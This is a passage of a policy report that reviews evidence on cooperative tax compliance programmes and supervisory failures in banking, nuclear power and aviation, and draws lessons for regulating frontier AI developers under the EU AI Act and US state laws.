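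In 2011 a research agency wrote to 3,025 organisations that each owed between €2m and €25m in tax; 895 replied and 669 gave complete answers. A board member rated the organisation's need for certainty and the quality of its controls, and a colleague who dealt with the tax authority rated how certain the organisation felt. Organisations with a greater need for certainty tended to have better controls (0.23), and those with better controls tended to feel more certain (0.32). The full model explained 12% of the variation in certainty.

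The 2014 survey measured the control framework with 22 statements instead of two and reached 271 of the 350 organisations in its sample. The coefficients were similar, at 0.25 and 0.24, and the model explained 32% of the differences in certainty. Unlike in 2011, organisations that wanted certainty clearly felt more certain than others. Goslinga, Siglé and Veldhuizen suggest several possible reasons for the change, including larger organisations in the second sample, different questions and growing public attention to tax avoidance.

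Both surveys support the reasoning behind the bargain, but neither tests the programme, because the analysis did not compare members with non-members. Huiskers-Stoop made that comparison for medium-sized organisations. She also reports 3,025 questionnaires and 895 replies in 2011, so she almost certainly used the same survey, and her results are not independent confirmation.

Huiskers-Stoop compared members and non-members on tax compliance, certainty, the cost of compliance and the relationship with the authority. She also asked respondents how they thought horizontal monitoring affected each. Directors of member companies were more positive on all four, even after she allowed for turnover, number of employees and whether the organisation was a business or a non-profit. Among financial and tax specialists, the differences remained only for certainty and the relationship. The apparent effect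 of membership on compliance and costs had more to do with the type and size of organisation. The specialists probably knew more about the daily work than the directors, which is a reason to give their answers more weight.

She concludes that horizontal monitoring probably improves all four outcomes, but also describes how the comparison could mislead. If the companies that sign covenants were already more careful about tax under traditional supervision, a survey would find that members comply better even if no company had changed its behaviour. Allowing for turnover and staff numbers doesn't remove this problem, because a company's attitude to tax isn't recorded in its accounts.

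Austria's pilot ran from 2011 until horizontal monitoring became law in 2019. It was open to companies with turnover above €40m and a record of compliance, if they had a control framework or were willing to build one. Each company went through a final audit, signed a declaration of intent and then usually met officials every three or six months. The officials' answers were not legally binding, though both sides generally kept to them. Fifteen groups of companies joined and two left early. The tax authority did not admit banks or the largest industrial groups, because their structures were too complex.

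Eberhartinger and Zieser (2021), in *The Effects of Cooperative Compliance on Firms' Tax Risk, Tax Risk Management*, surveyed nine of the thirteen remaining participants and 31 other large companies. Respondents rated changes on a scale from −3 (a strong decrease) to +3 (a strong increase). On average, participants reported a large rise in tax certainty (2.22) and a fall in tax risk (−0.78), while the other companies reported a slight fall in tax certainty (−0.39) and a rise in tax risk (1.19). Both groups reported higher compliance costs, averaging 0.22 for participants and 1.29 for the others, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the number of years each respondent was looking back over.

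The gap in certainty is very wide for a seven-point scale and is unlikely to be chance, even with nine participants. But all the answers are opinions about the past, from managers who ran their companies' part of the pilot. Participants compared the present with the year they joined, while most of the others looked back ten years. The pilot also seems to have attracted companies that were already well organised. Participants rated their management of tax risk at 5.48 out of 7, compared with 4.25 for the others, yet the two groups reported almost the same improvement.

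In the American Compliance Assurance Process, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reviews a company's transactions during the year. Eberhartinger and Zieser cite a study by Beck and Lisowsky, who used confidential IRS data and found that participants reduced the reserves they held against uncertain tax positions. A company has to justify those reserves in its accounts, so a reduction is better evidence of tax certainty than a survey answer. But other researchers found that the programme made heavy demands on IRS staff.

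### Openness towards the authority

An authority is more interested in whether companies give it more information. Goslinga, de Jonge and colleagues compared 102 members of the Dutch programme with 292 non-members, using 2014, 2016 and 2018 surveys of both the organisations and the tax officials who dealt with them. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Measure | Who gave the rating | Members | Non-members |
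|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about tax risks | Organisation | 5.61 | 3.68 |
| Openness about tax risks | Tax official | 4.79 | 3.20 |
| Working relationship | Organisation | 5.93 | 5.02 |
| Quality of control framework | Organisation | 4.84 | 4.20 |
| Quality of control framework | Tax official | 4.84 | 3.88 |
| Need for certainty | Organisation | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| Certainty about tax position | Organisation | 6.12 | 5.71 |
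| Burden of compliance costs | Organisation | 3.51 | 3.64 |
| Importance of compliance | Organisation | 6.42 | 6.24 |

Members had a greater need for certainty than non-members. They did not differ significantly in how much they cared about compliance or how cheap they found it. This suggests that certainty is what attracts companies to the programme.

The difference in openness is the largest in the table, at about 1.3 standard deviations on the organisations' own ratings. The officials saw a similar gap, so members' generous ratings of themselves cannot fully explain it. But the officials knew which organisations had signed a covenant, and may have rated them more favourably for it. Openness is also a condition of entry, so some of the gap must have existed before anyone joined.

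To separate the effect of membership from the effect of selection, Goslinga, de Jonge and colleagues compared members by how long they had been in the programme. Both companies (a coefficient of −0.23) and officials (−0.22) rated the control frameworks of long-standing members lower, the opposite of what would be expected if membership improved controls. Officials also reported worse working relationships with these members. Companies may work hard to get in and then give their controls less attention, or inspectors may turn to other companies once the covenant is signed. Nobody measured the same company twice, so the early members may also have been different from the start.

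More frequent contact was associated with better results. Officials gave higher openness ratings to members that had discussed their controls with them more often (0.29), and members that had consulted officials more often before filing found compliance less costly. The direction of cause is again uncertain, because open companies may ask for more meetings. Still, these results don't support the idea that an authority can admit a company and then leave it alone.

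### Effects on the tax returns

Opinions about openness matter less if tax returns are no more accurate. *The cooperative approach to corporate tax compliance* (Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues, 2022) examined accuracy using audits that the Dutch tax authority carried out specifically for the research. Inspectors normally audit companies they suspect, so audit results are a poor guide to companies in general. For this project, the authority drew a sample of 274 from the roughly 7,000 largest businesses, oversampling programme members. The final analysis covered 169 companies, 47 of them members, with both a completed survey and a full audit of value added tax (VAT) and corporate income tax.

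The auditors found errors in the VAT returns of 57% of the companies and the income tax returns of 59%. Where they made corrections, these averaged about €70,000 in VAT payable and €1.8m in taxable income.

A better working relationship with the tax authority was associated with smaller (−0.27) and fewer (−0.29) corrections to income tax, but had no significant association with corrections to VAT. Siglé and colleagues suggest that this is because the senior managers who meet the inspectors also decide how to handle income tax, while VAT is handled mostly by software and by staff who never meet the inspectors.

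This is the best available evidence that cooperation improves compliance, but it is fragile. The quality of the relationship on its own barely correlated with the size of income tax corrections (−0.05). The link appears only when the model holds other factors constant, including how fairly companies felt the authority treated them. Companies that felt fairly treated usually reported a good relationship too, so the estimate depends on separating two closely related opinions in a sample of 169. The model also links perceived fair treatment directly with *larger* corrections (0.29), a result that Siglé and colleagues can't explain.

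Programme membership had no significant effect of its own on either tax. Siglé and colleagues argue that the model may already capture the programme's benefits through the relationship and the company's openness. That is possible, but even the simple correlation between membership and smaller income tax corrections was weak (−0.12) and not statistically significant. The audits therefore give some support to cooperation in general but very little to the formal programme.

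Companies with better control frameworks had fewer corrections to both taxes, but the total amounts corrected were no smaller. One explanation is that a framework catches mistakes, such as a wrong code on an invoice, while the large corrections come from deliberate choices that senior people make outside the normal procedures. Siglé and colleagues also consider a more cynical explanation, that a company with excellent controls is better at hiding what it did on purpose. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

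None of these studies isolates the effect on tax revenue. Researchers would need to know what the same companies would have paid outside the programme, which is hard to establish because profits, tax rules and the companies themselves change every year. Eberhartinger and Zieser found no trend in the effective tax rates of the Austrian participants, which ranged from 14% to 33%. One would expect this if the pilot had no effect on revenue, but also if the participants had paid the right amount all along.

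The Dutch studies are also not fully independent of one another. The organisations surveyed in 2014 appear in more than one of them. Everyone who wrote the 2019 and 2021 papers worked for the tax authority, as did three of the audit study's four authors, one of whom had sat on the Stevens Committee. These researchers published several results unflattering to the programme, which is reassuring, but no outside team has repeated the audits.

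### From tax to frontier AI

The closest equivalent of an uncertain tax position is an evaluation result near a danger threshold. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 45%. The developer might record the model as below the threshold. A regulator might suspect that it would reach 55% with better tools. Neither is being dishonest, and both would benefit from discussing the result before engineers start to use the model.

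The tax control framework corresponds to the developer's safety framework, which sets thresholds and specifies who must test for them and what happens when a model reaches one. The other steps also have counterparts.

| Step | Cooperative tax programme | Possible version for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Covenant, after officials consider the company's openness and controls | Agreement or licence, after officials examine the safety framework |
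| Control framework | Finds doubtful transactions and refers them to the tax department | Requires tests and refers results near a threshold to senior staff |
| Disclosure | Uncertain position, before filing | Evaluation result near a threshold, before internal use or release |
| Early answer | How the authority will tax the transaction | Which safeguards or further tests the regulator expects |
| Later checks | Fewer audits | Less routine paperwork, but continued independent tests |
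| Exit | Return to ordinary audits | Full inspection and binding orders |

Meetings would have to be much more frequent. If officials met a developer only every three or six months, as in Austria's programme, the seven weeks between the alarming test and internal use in the earlier 20-week example could easily pass without a meeting.

The comparison with tax is weakest for early answers from the regulator. Tax law can be ambiguous, but it has statutes, earlier rulings and courts to settle disputes. More importantly, a tax authority can create certainty by committing to a position, because the company's main worry is that the authority will object. An AI regulator can promise not to punish a developer, but its approval can't make a model safe. Its answer would have to apply to a particular version of the model with particular tools and safeguards, and lapse when any of these changed.

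A developer would therefore get less certainty than a taxpayer. Since certainty seems to be the main attraction of the Dutch programme, a purely voluntary version for AI would have less to offer, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory. The regulator could still make the exchange more attractive by giving written reasons and allowing an appeal. Otherwise a developer that shelved a model on informal advice would have no decision to contest, like the Dutch company that drops its plan.

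The second difference is that a tax liability is a sum of money that both sides can estimate. A company that has paid too little can pay the rest later, with interest and a fine. This is why a tax system can function even though auditors found errors at more than half of the companies they examined. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon, no later payment will undo the harm. An AI regulator should therefore be more cautious about copying lighter checking than any other part of the bargain.

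An AI regulator also has less reason to copy the Dutch programme. The Dutch authority hoped to save staff time across thousands of companies, while an AI regulator would have only a handful to follow. The Austrian pilot excluded very complicated companies, so it does not show that cooperation can replace close checking of them.

Some of the findings about human behaviour probably carry over better. A safety framework may stop an engineer from forgetting a test but not a chief executive from overruling the result. Good relations between executives and officials may have little effect on how carefully other staff record failures, just as they seemed to have little effect on VAT. Standards may also slip after a company is admitted, so the regulator should re-examine the safety framework at fixed intervals instead of treating admission as proof of quality.

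There are too few developers for a regulator to repeat the Dutch surveys with statistically useful results, but it could borrow the idea of random audits. Each quarter it could choose some of a developer's evaluations at random, rerun them and compare the scores. If it kept these records from the start, which the Dutch authority did not do, it could see whether a developer's results were becoming less reliable while both sides still described their relationship as excellent.

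## Case studies: banking, nuclear power and aviation

Mistakes in banking, nuclear power and aviation are harder to correct afterwards than mistakes in tax. A failing bank can bring down others within days, and nobody can reverse a reactor accident or an air crash. Regulators in these industries have therefore had much closer access than tax inspectors, often for decades. Official investigators have also studied the industries' failures in detail, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, the corroded reactor found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019.

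### How the Federal Reserve follows a large bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, traditionally examined a bank once a year and judged its condition as of a single date. It still does this with smaller banks, but it assigns each of the largest firms a dedicated team that monitors it all year. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes these teams from inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which in 2016 supervised twelve of the sixteen firms in the central bank's top category.

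In 2014, the New York teams for these firms had the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or faulty financial models, added about nine per firm, bringing the typical total to about 21, not counting any staff from other agencies. The figures are approximate because they come from employees' own records of their hours.

Each member of a team deals with a particular part of the firm. The head talks to the chief executive and the board, financial analysts talk to the chief financial officer, and other specialists talk to the managers of each business. The team receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, can ask for any document the firm produces, and has access to its internal reporting systems. Supervisors are especially interested in reports written for the firm's directors, because these show what the directors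 know. In meetings, they ask managers how they reached a decision, and often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

When something looks wrong, the team can investigate it informally or open a formal examination, which takes longer and follows a set procedure. It also takes part in horizontal examinations, which compare the firm with others. In 2014, the teams spent about 60% of their hours on monitoring and other general work, 16% on horizontal examinations, and the rest on closer study of single firms.

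Even teams of this size can't read everything. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that supervisors mainly check the regular reports for changes and new developments. This is a sensible use of limited time, but supervisors can miss a danger that has been present for years.

In the decade before 2014, the New York Fed's supervisory teams spent about 90% of their hours in the banks' own offices. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 55%, and the New York Fed was moving the teams out permanently. Remote access to the banks' systems had become easy, and managers wanted supervisors to share information with one another and think more independently. An AI regulator could probably do much of its work remotely too, if it had the same right to see internal records.

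### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. Most bank customers have little reason to panic because the government insures their deposits up to a limit. But 94% of this bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, according to Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*

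On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8bn on bond sales and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40bn the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100bn the day after that, and regulators closed it.

Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses beforehand. The table, based on the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, shows what they knew and how they responded.

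| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Annual examinations found flaws in how the bank managed interest rate risk | Gave advice in writing or in conversation, with no formal finding until November 2022 |
| November 2021 | The bank had basic weaknesses in its plans for meeting withdrawals | Issued six formal findings but left the rating satisfactory |
| May 2022 | The bank's risk management was not effective | Issued three formal findings and lowered the governance rating in August |
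| From July 2022 | The bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals | Accepted that the shortfall was "operational" and did not order an immediate remedy |
| October 2022 | The bank expected its interest income to fall, having earlier forecast a rise | Issued a finding in November and planned a lower rating, which was not final when the bank failed |
| Second half of 2022 | Deposits were shrinking and losses on bonds were growing | Spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement that the bank never received |

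Tarullo distinguishes between dangers that supervisors underestimated and problems that they identified but did not pursue. A regulator needs different remedies for each.

Interest rate risk belongs mainly to the first group. Supervisors and outside analysts knew about the bonds, but supervisors did not treat interest rates as a serious danger to the bank until late 2022. The Federal Reserve's Inspector General, whose findings Tarullo cites, concluded that the safety of government bonds had reassured supervisors. They apparently overlooked that rising rates would reduce what the bank could get for the bonds if it sold them. Supervisors also relied on a standard measure of stable funding that excluded some kinds of deposit but counted this bank's large, uninsured accounts. More data would not have corrected either mistake. Supervisors needed to recognise that a measure suited to ordinary banks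 was misleading for this one.

The withdrawal test is the clearest example of a problem that supervisors identified but did not pursue. The bank broke a binding rule by failing the test, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that supervisors should have demanded immediate action. The bank's managers arranged some extra funding, but they also made the test's assumptions less cautious. They had already done something similar in April 2022, when a model showed that the bank was over its limit for interest rate risk. A frontier developer whose model failed a safety test could likewise change the test instead of the model. An AI regulator would therefore need to see the history of each test as well as the latest score.

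When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In a letter introducing the review by the Federal Reserve (2023), Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, wrote that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, instead argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had concentrated on procedures and minor risks rather than the bank's finances.

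The list of findings partly supports Newell. Only seven of the 31 dealt directly with interest rates or the ability to meet withdrawals, and only one of those concerned interest rates. Many of the others covered computer security, data and suppliers. But procedures were also part of the problem, since the bank had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. Newell also complains that supervisors knew of breaches and did not enforce the rules, which is an argument for firmer supervision rather than less.

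### Why the supervisors were slow to act

Supervisors needed the agreement of many colleagues. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had formal authority to rate the bank, but in practice it sought approval from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. Law or policy also required the Board staff's approval for enforcement action against a bank of this size.

Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure from about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. In an example the Federal Reserve gives from 2021, staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, but later dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The reviewers could not determine how much this change of culture contributed to the bank's failure.

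In February 2021 the bank grew past the $100bn threshold for closer supervision, and its supervisory team expanded from about 8 people to 20. But the Federal Reserve planned and staffed the new team only after that, partly because supervisors did not want to seem to apply large-bank standards early. The new team inherited satisfactory ratings and hesitated to lower them so soon. An AI company could cross a threshold for spending or computing power even faster, so a regulator would need to start learning about the company well before then.

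Those who checked the supervisors did not raise the alarm either. In 2022, Board staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks as "strong" and praised the new team's ability. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the group that coordinated large-bank supervision discussed Silicon Valley Bank in January 2023, about two months before the bank failed. The group accepted the planned downgrade for interest rate risk, and staff noted that the liquidity rating could go up or down depending on future withdrawals.

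A staff shortage probably contributed. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37%, while the number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3%. But a team of twenty already had the results of the failed withdrawal tests. More staff would have helped only if they had understood the danger better or been allowed to act sooner.

Tarullo argues that such delays are likely to recur. A bank that thinks a supervisor is too strict can complain to the agency's leaders or to Congress. Outsiders cannot easily tell when a supervisor is too lenient, and the consequences may take years to appear. In good times, most voters and politicians want banks to lend. When regulators proposed guidance on risky commercial property loans in 2006, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses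 on such loans.

Tarullo doubts that many supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of a job, since banks also want to hire rigorous people. He is more concerned about agency leaders, who can weaken supervision without changing any published rule. In 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its rating system so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance is deficient. A 2026 memorandum required specific approval for each horizontal examination. Tarullo was a governor of the Federal Reserve until 2017 and helped build the system that his successors are cutting back, so he is well informed but also has an interest in defending it. Still, his argument also applies to an AI regulator, which could keep all its legal rights to information while its leaders discouraged staff from using them.

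One possible remedy is to make some responses automatic. American law requires regulators to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. But Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital remained well above the minimum, because accounting rules let it leave out losses on bonds it hadn't sold. An automatic response to a dangerous evaluation result would have the same weakness if the evaluation measured the wrong thing. It would at least prevent delays like the one that followed the failed withdrawal tests, where the breach was already clear.

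### Resident inspectors and the reactor at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further than the Federal Reserve and keeps inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. It began the resident inspector programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Each site normally has at least two inspectors. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees. The rules also forbid staff to announce that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can walk around the plant, attend meetings and read the operator's records of faults. Specialists from regional offices carry out more inspections, and operators report performance figures every quarter.

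In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressure inside. If it had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its cooling water.

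The NRC's lessons-learned task force reported in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It concluded that the NRC, the plant's operator FirstEnergy and the industry had not followed up properly on similar problems at other plants. FirstEnergy had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not combined the information it already had into an accurate picture of the plant.

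Inspectors had some of that information. They knew that rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters of a radiation monitor, and that workers repeatedly had to clean deposits off the air coolers in the reactor building, but they did not connect these symptoms to corrosion of the lid. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, found that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given an inaccurate and incomplete picture of safety at the plant. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so inspectors had less reason to suspect that small faults had a serious common cause.

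Inspectors on site could not observe the lid from day to day because it was inside the reactor building, under insulation, and workers could examine it properly only when the reactor was shut down, usually about every two years. FirstEnergy had not removed all the deposits during earlier shutdowns, so nobody could see the metal underneath. The company also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid and the quality of its own inspections. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28m to avoid prosecution and accepted that its employees had made false statements. Even an inspector with an employee's access may depend on the company for the most important observation.

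The NRC also had a chance to find the damage earlier. After dangerous nozzle cracks were found at another plant in 2001, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned spring shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut down Davis-Besse by 31 December, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

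The NRC's Inspector General investigated that decision and concluded in December 2002 that it had been made in large part to spare FirstEnergy financial losses. The Inspector General also found that the NRC seemed to require absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the legal standard was reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman rejected the criticism. Staff did not know about the hole when they agreed to wait, but they did know that the nozzles might be cracked, and they had the power to insist on an inspection.

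Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had also waited for more evidence. In both cases the company could continue as before while officials tried to prove that something was wrong. For a frontier model, a legislator could reverse this burden of proof by requiring the developer to pause internal use after an alarming result until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. This would cause some unnecessary delays. Like a fine for concealment, it could also discourage testing unless the regulator could require tests.

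### Protected reports and pooled data in aviation

Aviation authorities have put more effort into learning about mistakes that caused no harm. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a hillside near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

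America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it confidential reports of incidents and near misses. The space agency NASA runs the system, because people might not confess a mistake to the authority that can suspend their licence. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report.

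The FAA may not use these reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional, the person sent a report within ten days, and they had no other violation in the previous five years. In terms of the disclosure calculation in the theory section, the FAA gives up the penalty for honest mistakes but keeps it for deliberate misconduct.

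Two other programmes work through the airlines. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report safety problems to a small committee that normally includes the airline, the employees' union and the FAA. The committee looks for a remedy, such as extra training, and excludes cases of intentional disregard for safety. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance, airlines collect data from ordinary flights to find patterns such as landings that are too fast. The data include bad landings that pilots may not report, or may not realise were so bad. The FAA has promised not to base penalties on the data, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

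Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme has combined these kinds of data from many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds and analyses the data. An airline can compare itself with the average without seeing a competitor's records. If several airlines each have a few ground-proximity warnings at the same airport, the pooled data can show that the approach route is the problem, which no airline could easily tell from its own data.

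Protections for people who report aviation incidents encourage reporting, but they don't produce a complete count. People report some kinds of event more than others, and a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that employees trust the system more. American airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but the whole decline can't be credited to reporting, because engines, navigation equipment and training have also improved.

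Confidentiality would be harder to protect in an AI version. Removing an airline's name can hide it among dozens of others that fly the same aircraft, but there are so few frontier AI developers that an expert could often guess which one a report came from. An AI version would therefore have to rely more on restricting who could read the reports and how they could use them. An independent recipient like NASA would still be useful for employees, who may fear their employer more than the regulator.

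### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

These programmes mainly monitor how people fly and maintain aircraft. The FAA approves new designs through a separate process, and the law allows it to delegate much of this work by authorising manufacturers' employees to check their own company's designs on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX accidents, Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. The FAA has delegated work in some form for decades, partly because it could never employ enough engineers to check every component.

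The 737 MAX had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. A fault in a single sensor could trigger the software repeatedly. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to lower speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which aviation authorities from several countries examined the certification, reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The review found that the FAA had received information about the system in fragments, and that Boeing had not updated some key documents as the design changed. The FAA could learn little about the version that entered service from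 an assessment of the original design. An AI regulator faces the same difficulty when a developer retrains a model after testing it.

In their 2020 final report, investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator in 2012. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA itself.

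These employees acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey that the House investigators obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a small change, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5bn, most of it to airlines and the victims' families, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

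Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. The FAA also failed to act on a known danger, as in the Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse cases. After the Lion Air crash, it told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, although it had the power to ground the fleet. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a correction the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA judged the risk acceptable for the months the correction would take, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis.

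Reporting had failed too. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, but they switched off the system that was moving the tail and landed safely. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out important symptoms and the steps they took to regain control. The engineers who worked on the aircraft overnight and the pilots who flew it the next morning did not know how serious the problem had been. A near-miss report would have helped only if it had been complete and had reached them within hours.

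Developers already run most of the safety tests on their own models, and a regulator probably couldn't take over all of them. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should run some of the most important tests itself, especially when a system is new or has changed since the last assessment. Where the regulator relies on a developer's employees, it would need to hear their concerns directly, without managers deciding what to pass on. Congress moved in this direction in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over the appointment of Boeing's representatives and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

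### Why failures give a partial picture

Investigators could reconstruct these cases because something had gone badly wrong. When a supervisor persuades a bank to abandon a dangerous investment, or a nuclear inspector gets a valve repaired in time, usually nothing happens that would prompt an investigation. Tarullo points out that reports on bank failures can't show how many other banks supervision saved. Aviation's near-miss reports record some narrow escapes, but usually no one can know which would have become accidents.

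Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges this problem and notes that staff completed the review of Silicon Valley Bank in less than seven weeks. They had not supervised the bank, but they were assessing their own institution. The Federal Reserve Inspector General's later *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) provides a partial check, and it too blamed the bank's concentrated customer base, rapid growth and weak controls. Neither report gives a full account of the discussions among supervisors, so readers often can't tell whether someone raised the right concern and a superior overruled it.

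Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many open findings as its peers, which shows that it stood out at the time. But its peers had around ten findings each, and most of those banks survived. A regulator that treated every finding as an emergency would impose large costs on sound firms. The case studies can't show when findings justify emergency action, because that also depends on how often firms with similar warnings did not fail.

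Tarullo concludes from studies of broad samples of banks that supervision has made banks safer on the whole, and cites one study in which on-site examinations were more effective than remote supervision. That finding is in tension with the New York Fed's decision to move its teams out of the banks. The studies also can't show whether supervision is good enough to catch a serious weakness in a bank that complies with the written rules.

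An AI regulator would have too few firms for such a sample, but it could record each serious warning when it arrives, along with what officials thought it meant, what they did and what happened next. Warnings that turned out to be harmless would be as useful as the others, because they would show how many unnecessary delays a stricter response would have caused.

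## Legal texts: what AI laws let regulators see

Whether warnings about frontier AI reach regulators depends mainly on four laws: the European Union's AI Act, SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, and an Illinois law that began as SB 315. The European and Californian laws already apply, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four require developers to send some safety information to an authority, but none gives regulators continuous access. Only the AI Act lets officials demand a developer's documents or test its models themselves.

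### What the European Commission receives and can demand

The strictest European rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Act gives them two weeks to do so, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training.

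Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 sets no number of days, only "without undue delay". The numbers come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most of the relevant developers have signed as a way to show that they comply. The deadline for a first report runs from the moment the developer learns of its model's involvement:

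- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights.

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

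The AI Office receives evaluation results less promptly. Developers that have signed the Code send it their safety framework, and a detailed Model Report when they put a model on the market. They must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools. But Kwon and Casper point out that the developer decides which changes are material, and could treat each of many small changes as too minor to count. A model that stays inside the company doesn't require a Model Report, so the AI Office would mainly see the safety framework, which describes procedures in general terms. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act itself probably covers most models in operational use inside a company, because it treats a company's own use of a system as putting it into service. They note, however, that important boundaries remain untested.

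Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission go beyond what developers send. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information if it states the legal basis, the purpose, the information it needs and a deadline. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company before the request, as the European Commission's guide to *Article 91* explains. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. The Commission can use this power when the documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate systemic risks. Article 92 therefore allows officials to open an investigation but doesn't give them a permanent right of access.

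Article 93 lets the Commission require corrective measures and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can offer commitments in talks held before the Commission requires any measures. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. This maximum also applies to companies that refuse a request, although Lawfare gives a lower one for them.

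The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. The Commission has said it will keep using "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool. This resembles cooperative compliance in tax, where authorities start with discussion and use compulsion only if that fails.

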